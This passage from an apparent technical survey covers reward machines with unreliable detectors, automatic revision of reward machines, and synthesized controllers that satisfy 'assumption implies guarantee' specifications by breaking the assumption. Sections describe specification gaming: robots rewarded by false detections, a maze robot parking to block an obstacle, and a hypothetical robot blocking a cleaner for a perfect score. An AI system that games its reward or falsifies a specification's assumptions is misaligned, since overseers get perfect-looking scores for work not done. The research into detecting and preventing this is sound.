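The extra knowledge helps because a single false label often conflicts with it. In a worked example from Parac, Ardon and colleagues, the task is to reach a red object, and the detector reports "red" but neither "circle" nor "triangle". With Naive tracking, the robot would count the task as finished. But every object in this grid has both a colour and a shape, and most cells are empty, so a false alarm is much more likely than a red object whose shape the detector missed. The Belief method gives a 0.94 probability that the robot hasn't reached red. If the detector reports "red" and "circle" together, the probability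 that the robot has reached red is 0.84.

The method also needs an estimate of how often the detector is wrong about each proposition. When the true error rate was 5%, assuming a rate of 2.5% did no harm, but assuming 10% reduced success to zero. In the study with the office grid, Parac and colleagues learn the reward machine itself from uncertain detections.

### Vision-language models as detectors

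A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can serve as a detector without special training. Li and colleagues tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in Traffic Light by asking it for the colour of the cell the car was in. On recorded trips, Naive and IBU tracked the machine's state almost as accurately with GPT-4o as with a detector trained for the task. Li and colleagues measured only tracking accuracy in this test and didn't train a policy.

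Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained policies with labels from Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The labels were almost perfect in the grid of shapes, but their accuracy varied in a simulated scene where a robot arm handles a drawer, a window and a cube. Labels for whether the drawer was locked were correct in 98% of images. When the model labelled the window as fully open, the label was correct only 43% of the time. The window was open in 36% of all images, so that label was little better than a guess.

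| Task | Naive | IBU | Belief | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The Belief method compensated for the bad labels in every task except closing and locking. A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 there with the same labels, so the harm from bad labels also depends on the learning algorithm. The comparison slightly favours Belief, because Naive and IBU ran with simpler reward machines in this scene. Parac, Ardon and colleagues also used tests in the simulator to select each run's best policy, which a designer without correct labels couldn't do.

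Correlated errors remain a concern. In the grid, Parac, Ardon and colleagues flipped every label independently, so they didn't test the kind of error that makes IBU fail in the mine. In the scene with the robot arm, Gemma labeled only every tenth image and a program filled in the labels between, so one wrong label could affect about ten steps in a row. The Belief update treats each of those steps as separate evidence. The rules about possible combinations reduce the effect of such errors, but not when the repeated error describes something possible, such as when an unlocked window is mistaken for an open one.

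### When the detector also determines the reward

Suppose the designer of the mine has no correct labels and lets the naive detector drive the reward machine. Digging in the 0.6 cell and walking to the depot now earns 1, the same as delivering gold, so every trip reinforces the mistake. Because there is a penalty for moving, the robot earns more by fetching the pyrite whenever that trip is shorter. With IBU, the designer could set the reward at the depot equal to the belief that the robot has gold. A robot that digs seven times in the 0.3 cell would then raise its reward from 0.3 to 0.92 without finding anything. The confused policy from Li and colleagues' experiment would be the best policy for the reward as written.

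Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut. A vision-language model monitored the arm and gave a reward when it classified the task as complete, often too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the object. Over five runs, the reward rose during training but the arm never completed the task.

To fix this, Gumbsch and colleagues have a second vision-language model rewrite the instruction, using a few expert demonstrations. A program scores each version by the share of unfinished moments that the first model correctly rejects, plus one hundredth of the share of finished ones that it accepts. An instruction that makes the model always answer "no" therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search rarely recovers once it finds such an instruction, so they run it several times. The rewritten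 instructions led to better policies across their tasks.

False alarms are a particular concern because a learner seeks out whatever earns reward. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of errors in both directions from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and two out of five to one that had opened a drawer successfully. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that adding false rewards in simulation slowed learning and did more harm than leaving out the rewards for following instructions altogether.

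Detecting simple events and leaving the rest to a reward machine seems to reduce the risk. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) used recordings to train a detector for individual propositions, such as whether a drawer is open, and had the learner compute its own rewards from the detections. The learner found policies that succeeded under the correct labels in both a gridworld and a robotics simulation. They also trained a network on the same recordings to predict the reward for whole tasks. In the robotics simulation, the policy trained with that network earned a high return under the predicted rewards but almost none under the correct ones. The recordings contained few or no examples of some complete tasks, which probably made the network's predictions for those tasks unreliable, whereas examples of the individual propositions were easier to find.

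Parac, Ardon and colleagues also took their rewards from their detector, and most of their policies for the robot arm worked well despite the poor labels for the window. Those policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, so the arm could not find positions that fool the detector by trial and error. Only the robots in the grid of shapes learned by acting, and the detector made almost no mistakes there. It is still unknown how the arm would have behaved if it had practised with the unreliable window detector.

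## Revising a reward machine when experience contradicts it

The robots in the mine had a correct reward machine but unreliable detectors. When the mistake is in the machine itself, experience can reveal it, because a reward machine predicts which rewards should follow any sequence of events. If the real reward comes from another source, such as a person who checks whether the coffee has arrived, a program can compare the predicted and real rewards after each episode and replace the machine when they disagree. Several methods do this, differing mainly in how much disagreement they treat as chance.

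### Traces that contradict a machine

Parac and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trace. A goal trace comes from an episode that ended in success, a dead-end trace from one that ended in failure, and an incomplete trace from one that hadn't ended when the trace stopped. Their machines have an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure. A machine is valid for a goal trace if the trace takes it to the accepting state, for a dead-end trace if the trace takes it to the rejecting state, and for an incomplete trace if the trace takes it to neither.

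Suppose a designer writes the coffee errand in the wrong order, as "office, then coffee". The robot picks up coffee, walks to the office and succeeds, but the machine has registered only the office, its first event, and is still in a working state. This one goal trace shows that the machine is wrong.

### One errand, two mistakes

A made-up example shows why experience reveals some mistakes more readily than others. In one building, a robot must bring both coffee and mail to the office, but the designer's reward machine requires only coffee. In another building, coffee is enough, but the reward machine also requires mail. In both buildings, a person in the office ends the episode as a success once the robot arrives with everything actually needed.

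| Trip | Machine omits mail, but mail is needed | Machine requires mail, but coffee is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, office | Machine: success. Person: unfinished. | Machine: unfinished. Person: success. |
| Coffee, mail, office | Both: success. | Both: success. |

A trip with coffee alone would expose either mistake, but only the machine that is too lax rewards that trip, so its mistake shows up the first time the learner makes it. The machine that is too strict gives no reward for coffee alone, and every trip it does reward succeeds, so a learner that follows it closely will keep fetching the mail and see no evidence of the mistake. The learner may still make the shorter trip by chance, especially early in training, or pass the office with coffee on its way to the mail room. These accidents stop once it has settled into fetching the mail first.

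Detecting a mistake therefore depends on a success signal from outside the machine and on exploration that reaches the case where the two machines differ. Without the person in the office, the lax machine would keep rewarding trips without mail, and no trace would contradict either machine.

### When one mismatch is enough

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses the simplest rule. Its program trains a policy with the current reward machine. If the rewards in an episode differ at any step from those the machine predicts for the same events, the program stores the trace as a counterexample. It then looks for the smallest machine that fits all the stored counterexamples.

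Under this rule, a slip by the robot doesn't count as evidence that the machine is wrong. In the office environment, the robot slips to each side with a probability of 0.05. A slip may ruin a trip, but it also changes the trace, and the program checks the machine's prediction for the events that actually occurred. Counting failed attempts to collect a flag would not separate slips from errors in the machine.

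After the program detects an error, it can lose correct knowledge when it infers a new machine. Suppose it starts from the machine that omits mail. On the first trip with coffee alone, the learner reaches the office and gets no reward, which gives the program one counterexample. The smallest machine that fits this trace has a single state and never gives any reward. The designer was right that coffee and the office matter, but the program loses this knowledge because it infers the new machine only from the stored traces. The learner then has to find a complete trip by chance, without guidance. After it succeeds with coffee, mail and the office, one of the smallest machines that fit the traces gives a reward for mail and then the office. A trip with mail alone would contradict that machine too.

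This preference for small machines also affects which mistakes remain. A small machine tends to leave out conditions, and the learner's attempts then reveal what is missing. A person may add an unnecessary step out of caution, and the method keeps that step until a trace contradicts it.

Xu and colleagues prove that their basic method almost surely finds a machine equivalent to the true one on every sequence of events that can occur, and with it an optimal policy. The proof relies on exploration that eventually tries every possible path, and on episodes of at least

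$$2^{|\mathcal{M}|+1}(|\mathcal{A}|+1)-1$$

moves, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of states in the environment and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number in the true machine. For an office with 108 cells and a three-state machine, this is about $2.6 \times 10^{33}$ moves. Their office episodes lasted 1,000. Finding the smallest machine is also computationally hard, so the experiments used a faster method without the guarantee.

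Across four office tasks, the learner that revised its reward machine reached optimal policies within 150,000 steps, while Q-learning given a list of the events so far and a hierarchical neural learner reached only 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000. In a traffic task, it needed 100,000 steps, while the other two still earned near-zero reward after as many as two million.

### Rewards that vary by chance

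The rule fails when the same events can bring different rewards. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, describe a miner who sells two types of ore at varying prices. One type sells for 0.8 to 1.2 and the other for 0.9 to 1.3. Two trips with identical events usually earn different amounts, so no ordinary reward machine fits both. Even if the program never sees an exact repeat, it may add states to explain differences that are only noise.

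Their machines output a distribution of rewards, and the program knows in advance a bound $\epsilon_c$ on how far a reward can stray from its mean. A reward $r_i$ contradicts the machine only if

$$|r_i - \mathbb{E}[d_i]| > \epsilon_c$$

where $d_i$ is the distribution that the machine predicts at that step. In the mine, $\epsilon_c$ is 0.2. If the machine predicts a mean of 1.0, a sale at 1.15 could be luck, but one at 1.25 is a contradiction.

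The program first tries to keep the machine's structure and change only its predicted means. If the machine treats both ores alike, the program could move their shared mean from 1.0 to 1.05, which is within 0.2 of the sale at 1.25. This works as long as no earlier sale brought less than 0.85. If sales have brought both 0.82 and 1.27, no single mean is within 0.2 of both, so the program has to infer a new structure, which can separate the two ores.

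Over ten runs in the mine, this method learned an optimal policy faster than one that replayed each surprising trip 20 times and averaged the rewards. Xu and colleagues' method ran out of time as it tried larger and larger machines. In a farming task, the averaging method got stuck because the learner rarely saw the same sequence twice. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

The result depends on the bound being reasonably tight. If success earns 1 and failure 0, and the designer sets the bound at 0.5, a machine that predicts 0.5 for every visit to the office is consistent with both outcomes, so no trip could show that coffee matters. Corazza and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that noise never completely hides the difference between two rewards.

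### Events that may not have happened

A mismatch is harder to interpret when the detectors are unreliable. If the robot succeeds without a recorded visit to the coffee machine, either the errand doesn't require coffee or the detector missed the visit. Prob-IRM is a method designed for this problem. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version, which was for small grids. The 2026 version adds neural networks and handles continuous worlds.

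Prob-IRM starts by turning each detector reading into a probability. Suppose a coffee detector is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee, and 2 of the 108 cells contain coffee. By Bayes' rule, a detection means coffee with probability

$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

The probability is this low because the robot spends most of its time in cells without coffee, where even rare false alarms add up. Prob-IRM then updates its belief about the machine's state in the same way as Independent Belief Updating, so it has the same double counting when a robot stays in place. Parac and colleagues report that this does little harm in practice.

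Prob-IRM converts each uncertain trace into ten definite ones by random draws, then infers a machine from them. If coffee had a probability of 0.65 on a successful trip, six or seven of the ten traces will typically include coffee. All ten count as goal traces, because Parac and colleagues assume that the robot always knows for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. They suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information.

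Each distinct trace becomes an example with a penalty, which grows with the number of times the trace came up in the draws. The penalties also give goal, dead-end and incomplete traces equal total weight in the draws, because a random policy rarely succeeds. A program called ILASP, which learns logical rules from examples, then searches for the machine $H$ with the lowest score:

$$S(H) = \text{length}(H) + \sum_{e \text{ unexplained by } H} \text{penalty}(e)$$

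The program adds rules to a machine only if they explain enough examples. This keeps it from adding a state for every false detection, but can also make it dismiss a real exception as noise. In Parac and colleagues' example, the robot succeeds by visiting either A or B, an extra transition carries a penalty of 6, and the penalties for unexplained examples total 10. After one trip to each place, ignoring B adds a penalty of only 5, so the program chooses a machine that accepts only A. After a second trip to B, it switches to a machine that accepts only B. It can alternate between the two forever, even with perfect detectors. Each switch takes more evidence than the last, and the hundredth machine would need about 500 million new trips.

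Prob-IRM starts this search for a new machine only after a minimum number of episodes, and only if the average error since the last revision exceeds 0.6. It records the error at the end of each episode as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the machine assigned to the actual outcome (success, failure or unfinished). An error of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 0.55. The program keeps the old machine unless the new one has a better score.

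The averaging makes a needlessly strict machine even harder to detect. If the machine that omits mail gives success a probability of 0.95 on a trip with coffee alone, the actual outcome, "unfinished", has a probability of at most 0.05, so the error is at least 3.0. The learner keeps making this trip, and the average soon passes the threshold. With the machine that needlessly requires mail, the learner might skip the mail on only one trip in twenty. If the machine gives success a probability of 0.01 on those trips, each has an error of 4.6, but together they raise the average by only 0.23. If the other trips had no error, the learner would have to skip the mail on about 13% of trips to trigger a search. A lower threshold would help. In Parac and colleagues' tests on the errand with coffee and mail, results hardly changed for thresholds between 0, which allows a search after every batch of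 episodes, and 2.

| Method | What may vary by chance | When the machine counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | the robot's moves | one reward differs from the prediction |
| Corazza and colleagues | the moves and the size of rewards | one reward is outside the known bound |
| Prob-IRM | the detected events | the average error is too high and another machine scores better |

### How the learned machines compare with correct ones

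Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three errands in the office and three tasks in a world of moving coloured balls, where the learner must touch certain colours in order. They compared it with three other learners. One had a correct hand-written machine and the same way of tracking beliefs, one learned machines but treated every detection as true, and one had a recurrent network with no machine. The office results cover five sets of ten random maps, and the ball results cover five random seeds.

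In the main tests, only the detector for the first required event was unreliable, except in the errand that needs both coffee and mail, where both detectors were. A detection was correct with a probability of 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. Because only two of the 108 cells have coffee, even a coffee detector that is right on about 99.5% of steps gives a probability of only 0.8.

Prob-IRM solved the coffee errand and the errand with mail about as reliably as the learner with the correct machine, but it took longer because it first had to find a machine. In the longer task of visiting A, B, C and D in order, it did well at the two higher levels but worse at 0.8, because of one difficult seed. The recurrent network never solved any office task reliably. The learner that trusted every detection did well in the office without noise and much worse with it. In the world of balls, Prob-IRM solved all three tasks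 at every noise level, while the recurrent network learned two of them more slowly and made no progress on the longest.

At the 0.8 level, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If each of five events has a 0.8 chance of appearing in a random draw, only about a third of the draws contain all five. Searching for machines also became slow. In the task with four places, it took 27% of the training time on average at the 0.8 level, and up to 75%.

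A machine that describes an errand perfectly can still be a poor choice for a robot with bad detectors. In one test, all the detectors needed for the coffee errand were unreliable, and the learned machine did better than the correct, hand-written one. The hand-written machine could jump straight from its start state to the accepting state if "coffee" and "office" seemed to occur together. The chance of this was small at each step but accumulated over an episode, and Prob-IRM ends an episode once the machine has at least a 0.5 probability of being in a terminal state. The learned machine built up this probability more slowly, so fewer episodes ended early.

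Conversely, a learned machine can fit every trace and still get the task wrong. Parac and colleagues imagine an office that the robot can reach only through the coffee room. The simplest valid machine then requires only a visit to the office, since no trace can include the robot arriving without coffee. This error does no harm unless someone opens a second door that bypasses the coffee room, in which case the machine would treat the task as complete even if the robot arrived without coffee.

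### Starting from a machine that a person wrote

In these experiments, the programs learned machines from data. Prob-IRM begins with a machine that never leaves its start state, so its results show how well a program can do without a person's knowledge, but not how quickly it would fix a mistake in a hand-written machine or how much of the correct part it would keep.

Each time Prob-IRM infers a reward machine, it also generates example traces from the previous machine and includes them at a quarter of the usual weight. On the longest task with coloured balls, this made learning much faster. If a designer supplied the first machine, its correct parts would survive a revision more easily than in Xu and colleagues' method. But the generated traces would also reflect the designer's mistakes, so real traces would have to outweigh them.

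*Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, by Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021), comes closest to correcting a person's machine. The designer supplies advice as finite-state machines, each specifying that certain sequences of events might earn a positive reward and that no others can. The program searches only for reward machines that agree with the advice, which can make the search up to a hundred times faster. If a sequence that the advice rules out earns a positive reward, the program discards that piece of advice.

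The program discards a contradicted piece of advice instead of repairing it. If a designer combines "the robot must have coffee" with "the robot must have mail" in one piece, a single success without mail removes both conditions, but if she gives them separately, it removes only the false one. Advice that is too permissive is never contradicted, because it only marks which sequences might bring a reward. It does little harm, since the program still learns the actual rewards from experience. Advice that is too strict, such as the needless mail condition, can keep the learner away from the trip that would disprove it. Neider and colleagues prove that their method still converges to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough, but convergence again depends on exploration eventually reaching such trips.

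A person's mistake may also be in the labels. For example, the coffee machine may have moved from A to C while the label "coffee" is still attached to A. If C has its own label, a program like Xu and colleagues' can infer "C, then office", and the robot succeeds despite the false label. If C has no label, a trip through C and a trip that misses it can produce the same trace but earn different rewards, so no reward machine that uses only those labels can fit both. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, avoid this problem by writing the machine's conditions in terms of the raw state, such as the robot's coordinates. Their program also starts with a single-state machine and revises it whenever a predicted reward differs from the real one.

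*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the machine's labels and structure from the policy of an agent that already performs the task well. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. This method needs no success signal, but it assumes that the agent's habits are necessary for the task. If an agent in the building where coffee is enough always fetches the mail first, the inferred machine may include fetching the mail as a step.

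Language models now write reward machines too, and a person may still have to correct them. In *ARM-FM* (2025), one model writes the machine and a second model or a person criticises it. In a puzzle with a locked door, the first machine had no transition for a robot that picks up the key and then drops it, so a person had one added. In tasks with a robot arm, the rewards led the learner to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a person rescaled them. No one had to correct any of the 1,000 machines written for another set of puzzles, although a language model judged whether those were correct.

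Prob-IRM's validity test would probably have missed both of the mistakes that people corrected. A robot that has dropped its key, or that holds an object without moving it, hasn't finished its task, so its trace is incomplete. The machine is in neither terminal state, which is consistent with an incomplete trace. A machine can therefore pass the test on every trace the learner produces even if its intermediate rewards keep the learner from ever finishing.

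## Controllers that succeed by breaking the specification's assumptions

A program can detect when experience contradicts a reward machine and revise the machine. Some specifications, however, become easier to satisfy when their assumptions about the world are false. Engineers write these specifications as $A \Rightarrow G$, meaning that if the environment satisfies the assumption $A$, the system must provide the guarantee $G$.

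| $A$: the environment behaves as assumed | $G$: the system does its job | $A \Rightarrow G$ |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

If $A$ is false, the specification holds whatever the system does. A system that can influence its environment can therefore succeed either by doing its job or by making $A$ false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises the owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

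### Computing a controller from a formula

Reactive synthesis computes a controller from a specification like this, without any training. It treats the task as a game in which, at each turn, the environment chooses the inputs, such as sensor readings or another robot's move, and the controller chooses the outputs. The controller wins if $A \Rightarrow G$ holds over the infinite run. A specification is realizable if some controller strategy wins against every behaviour of the environment, and the synthesis program then outputs such a strategy as a finite-state machine.

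For temporal logic in general, the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Engineers therefore often use a restricted form called Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), which is much faster to solve. They use it for robot controllers and also, as in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for shields. In GR(1), $A$ and $G$ are each a list of conditions of three types:

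- initial conditions, about the first moment ("the robot starts in the lower right corner")
- safety conditions, about every step ("the robot never enters an occupied cell")
- liveness conditions, about things that must keep happening for ever ("the robot visits the upper left corner infinitely often")

Without assumptions, many tasks would be impossible, because the environment could do anything. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) describes programs that add assumptions automatically. If no controller can meet the specification, such a program computes a behaviour of the environment that defeats every controller, adds an assumption that rules out that behaviour, and tries again. Each new assumption makes the task easier, but it may also be another condition the controller can break.

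GR(1) closes part of this loophole. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) explains that the controller may violate a safety guarantee only after an assumption has already failed. Bloem and colleagues give an example in which the environment is assumed to keep sending requests forever, but never to repeat one before the controller has granted it. The controller must grant each request at the next step. If it never grants anything, the environment has to break an assumption after its first request, either by sending another or by sending no more. The controller therefore wins if the specification is read as a plain implication from assumptions to guarantees. Under the GR(1) rule it loses, because it misses its deadline before the environment breaks an assumption. But if the guarantee only requires the controller to grant each request eventually, there is no deadline to miss,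 and it can again win by granting nothing.

### Two robots and one passage

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show how a standard tool uses the part of the loophole that remains. Their example is a maze three cells wide and two high. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so only the middle column connects the two rows. The robot starts in the lower right corner and has to visit that corner and the upper left one infinitely often. A moving obstacle starts in the lower left corner. Each can move one cell at a time into a free cell, and the obstacle moves first.

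If an obstacle stayed in the middle column forever, the robot could not do its job. The designer therefore assumes that the obstacle is another robot whose own errand takes it to the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often, so it has to keep clearing the passage.

The designer intended the robot and the obstacle to take turns. The robot would wait while the obstacle went up through the passage to the upper right corner, and then the robot would go up and visit the upper left. They would return in the same way.

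The GR(1) tool slugs computed a different strategy. The robot waits until the obstacle has gone up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can never visit that corner again, so $A$ is false and the specification holds. If the obstacle doesn't set off at once, the robot parks in the middle column and traps the obstacle. Either way, the robot never visits the upper left corner. The GR(1) rule about safety guarantees doesn't prevent this, because parking breaks only a liveness guarantee.

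### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

Majumdar and colleagues add a second requirement, which they call non-conflictingness. At every point of every run, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its liveness assumptions. Let $L(f)$ be the set of infinite runs that can occur with controller $f$, $L_A$ the set of runs that satisfy those assumptions, and $\text{pfx}$ the set of all finite beginnings of the runs in a set. The requirement is

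$$\text{pfx}(L(f)) = \text{pfx}(L(f) \cap L_A)$$

The test requires that every beginning of a run possible under the controller can be continued so that the assumptions hold. The slugs controller fails this test once the robot has parked permanently.

A designer can't get the same effect by adding a clause to the formula, because such a formula applies to each run separately, while non-conflictingness depends on which other runs were possible. If the obstacle never uses an exit, the run can look the same whether the exit was open or closed.

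The algorithm itself therefore has to change. The ordinary one works outwards from the system's goal and collects the states from which the system can win. With one assumption and one guarantee, it accepts a state for any of these reasons:

1. The state is a goal state, and the system can keep the run among winning states.
2. The system can force the run into a state already known to be closer to the goal.
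3. The state is not one that the assumption requires the environment to visit, and the system can keep the run away from all such states.

The third reason allows necessary waiting, since the robot may have to wait until the obstacle moves as the specification assumes. But it also allows the robot to stay parked forever, and the algorithm may rank the two equally. Majumdar and colleagues tighten it by requiring at least one possible move, by the system or the environment, that brings the run closer to the system's goal. Their controller then always chooses moves that shorten the path to that goal. The environment can lengthen the path again, but only while it delays satisfying its assumptions.

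The system might still keep reaching its own goals forever in a run where the assumptions fail. The program can check for this and, if necessary, add the places that the environment should visit to the system's own goals.

In the worst case, the number of symbolic steps grows at the same rate as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis. In practice the new controllers took longer to compute and were much larger:

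| Maze (columns by rows) | Ordinary algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 by 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 by 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 by 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every controller from the ordinary algorithm blocked the obstacle. These controllers are probably small because parking in the obstacle's way takes little planning. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, blocking became impossible, and the ordinary controller for the 3-by-20 maze grew from 64 states to 3,926, compared with 6,000 for the non-conflicting one. Much of the difference in size therefore comes from the extra states a controller needs to do its task instead of blocking the obstacle.

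Non-conflictingness also assumes that the obstacle can take whichever way the robot leaves open. Suppose the obstacle has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can reach the upper right. A robot waiting in the passage would then block it, even though the obstacle has an open route in the model. The model omits the need to recharge, much as the household robot's model omits the battery.

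### What other remedies give up

Bloem and colleagues had earlier compared the available remedies against four goals and found that none met all of them. The goals were that a system should do its job when the assumptions hold, do it as well as possible when they fail, keep trying when success isn't certain, and let the environment fulfil the assumptions made about it.

| Remedy | What it does | What it gives up |
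|---|---|---|
| GR(1) rule on safety | stops the controller from breaking a safety guarantee first | leaves the loophole for liveness open |
| Error-resilient synthesis | keeps the guarantees despite some broken safety assumptions | gives no help beyond that limit |
| Robust synthesis | keeps small failures of the assumptions from causing large failures of the guarantees | plans only for the worst case, so it may do less than it could in a friendlier environment |
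| Assume-guarantee synthesis | computes controllers for both sides, each of which works with any partner that meets its own specification | may find no solution even though the two sides could succeed together |
| Rational synthesis | computes a strategy for every component that it can't improve on by deviating | may fail if another component changes its behaviour, even if it still meets its specification |

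D'Ippolito and colleagues (2013) define an assumption-preserving system as one that never prevents the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. Their best-effort system may prevent this, but only when no system could achieve the guarantee without doing so.

To ensure that the system is assumption-preserving, a designer can check in advance that the environment can fulfil $A$ whatever the system does. This check is synthesis with the roles of system and environment swapped. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) likewise requires assumptions that the system can't trivially falsify. It rules out, for example, the assumption that a signal the system controls will eventually be high, because the system can keep the signal low for ever.

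Bloem and colleagues call the advance check rather strong. In the maze, for example, the specification fails the check even though a good controller exists, because the robot can always keep the obstacle from entering a corner.

### Assumptions that fail without the controller's help

An assumption may also be false from the start. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) describes both problems with a real robot that carried cargo between stations.

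An early specification assumed that after the forklift turned, its distance sensor would no longer detect an obstacle. In a corner of the room, the forklift turned, faced another wall and stopped. The corner, rather than anything the controller did, made the assumption false.

Sensor errors had a similar effect in a later version that ran without pauses. The forklift falsely detected a station and stopped to unload. The reading then changed while it stood still, which the assumptions ruled out, and the forklift went into an endless loop of stopping. In another case, flickering readings indicated more than two obstacles between stations, the most the specification allowed, and the forklift no longer stopped for obstacles. Once an assumption has failed, the controller can satisfy the formula without doing anything useful.

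The controller itself caused the failure in a case with two other assumptions: that the station reading doesn't change while the forklift stands still, and that a forklift driving forwards eventually leaves the station. The computed controller drove forwards on a station and, if it was still there one step later, stopped for good. By standing still, it kept the second assumption from ever coming true.

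A designer can tell the two problems apart by asking whether the assumption would have held if the controller had behaved as she wanted. It would not have held in the corner, so she has to correct her description of the room. It would have held at the station, so learning more about stations wouldn't help her. Maoz and Ringert found the cause because their tool labelled each of the controller's transitions with its purpose, which could be to prevent an assumption from being fulfilled. They then rewrote the assumption. The controller they diagnosed had 80 states, but the final ones had 2,888 and 3,412, too many to inspect by hand.

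Software can search for this loophole before synthesis. Klein and Pnueli (2010) call a specification well-separated if the system can't force the environment to break its assumptions. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that replaces the system's job with an impossible one and drops its other obligations. If the system can still win, it can do so only by making $A$ fail. *Spectra* (2019) presents a specification language with a similar check and describes the loophole as a common problem. The language's tools can also find a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the loophole.

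Conner and colleagues computed controllers for simulated robots and a real quadcopter. Some of their specifications were realizable but produced controllers that entered cycles from which the goal was unreachable. Their software now checks every computed strategy for such cycles and does not build a controller if it finds any. If the well-separation check fails, the software only issues a warning.

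### Whether a learner would do the same

All of these controllers came from computation. A made-up example shows why a learner would have the same incentive. Suppose the office robot can deliver coffee only after a cleaner has refilled the machine. $A$ is "the cleaner reaches the kitchen", $G$ is "the robot delivers coffee", and the learner receives a reward of 1 at the end of each episode if $A \Rightarrow G$ held. Its expected reward is

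$$P(A \Rightarrow G) = 1 - P(A \text{ true and } G \text{ false})$$

The cleaner always comes unless something blocks the way, and the robot spills one cup in ten. The robot earns 0.9 on average if it does its job. If it blocks the cleaner by standing in the kitchen doorway, it earns 1 every time, and the training log would show a perfect score. A robot that never spilled would only match that score, and random exploration would probably find the doorway first.

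No published experiment appears to have shown a learner making an environment assumption false in this way. The closest evidence concerns learners that avoid triggering a requirement. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) trained Q-learners in FrozenLake, a small grid with holes. The formula required them to reach the goal, avoid the holes and visit a square called "reset" if they had earlier entered one called "act". A route through both squares and a route that avoided "act" each took eight moves. Bacchiani counts the reset clause as vacuous on a successful run if the run would still have satisfied the formula had "reset" been unreachable.

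Each kind of reward had 50 training runs. Learners rewarded only for satisfying the formula satisfied the clause vacuously, by avoiding "act", about 24 percentage points more often than comparable policies did. Learners with potential-based shaping did so about 17 points less often than comparable policies, although this shaping doesn't change which policies are best. The ordinary task reward made no clear difference. Avoiding "act" does no harm here, so the result shows only that the form of the reward can affect how often learners satisfy a clause vacuously. In a taxi task, learners avoided the trigger for a maintenance duty under all three rewards, including the one that ignored the formula, so avoidance alone doesn't show that a learner is exploiting the formula.

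A designer can remove the incentive by leaving $A$ out of the reward. Synthesis needs $A$ because the controller has to succeed in every environment, but a learner only has to do well in the one where it trains. If the office robot were rewarded only for $G$, it would get no reward for standing in the doorway.

In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023) build the assumption into the training environment instead. In one of their examples, each learner controls the traffic light at one of nine connected intersections and relies on assumptions about its neighbours. It learns to maximise the probability of meeting its own guarantee while an opponent makes the neighbours behave as badly as those assumptions allow. Kazemi and colleagues warn against giving every intersection the rule "if my neighbours stay within safe limits, so will I", because all nine could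 exceed the limits together and each would still satisfy its rule.

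## Safety shields built on a wrong model of the environment

A shield needs some model of the environment to predict which actions would break a safety rule, so its designer cannot avoid making assumptions about the environment, as the designer of a reward can. If the model is wrong, the shield may allow a fatal action or block a harmless one that the learner needs.

### From a safety rule to a shield

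Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from two finite-state machines. One represents the safety rule and enters an error state as soon as a trace of actions and observations breaks the rule. The other, called the abstraction, is a coarse model of the environment and enters its own error state as soon as the environment does something the model rules out.

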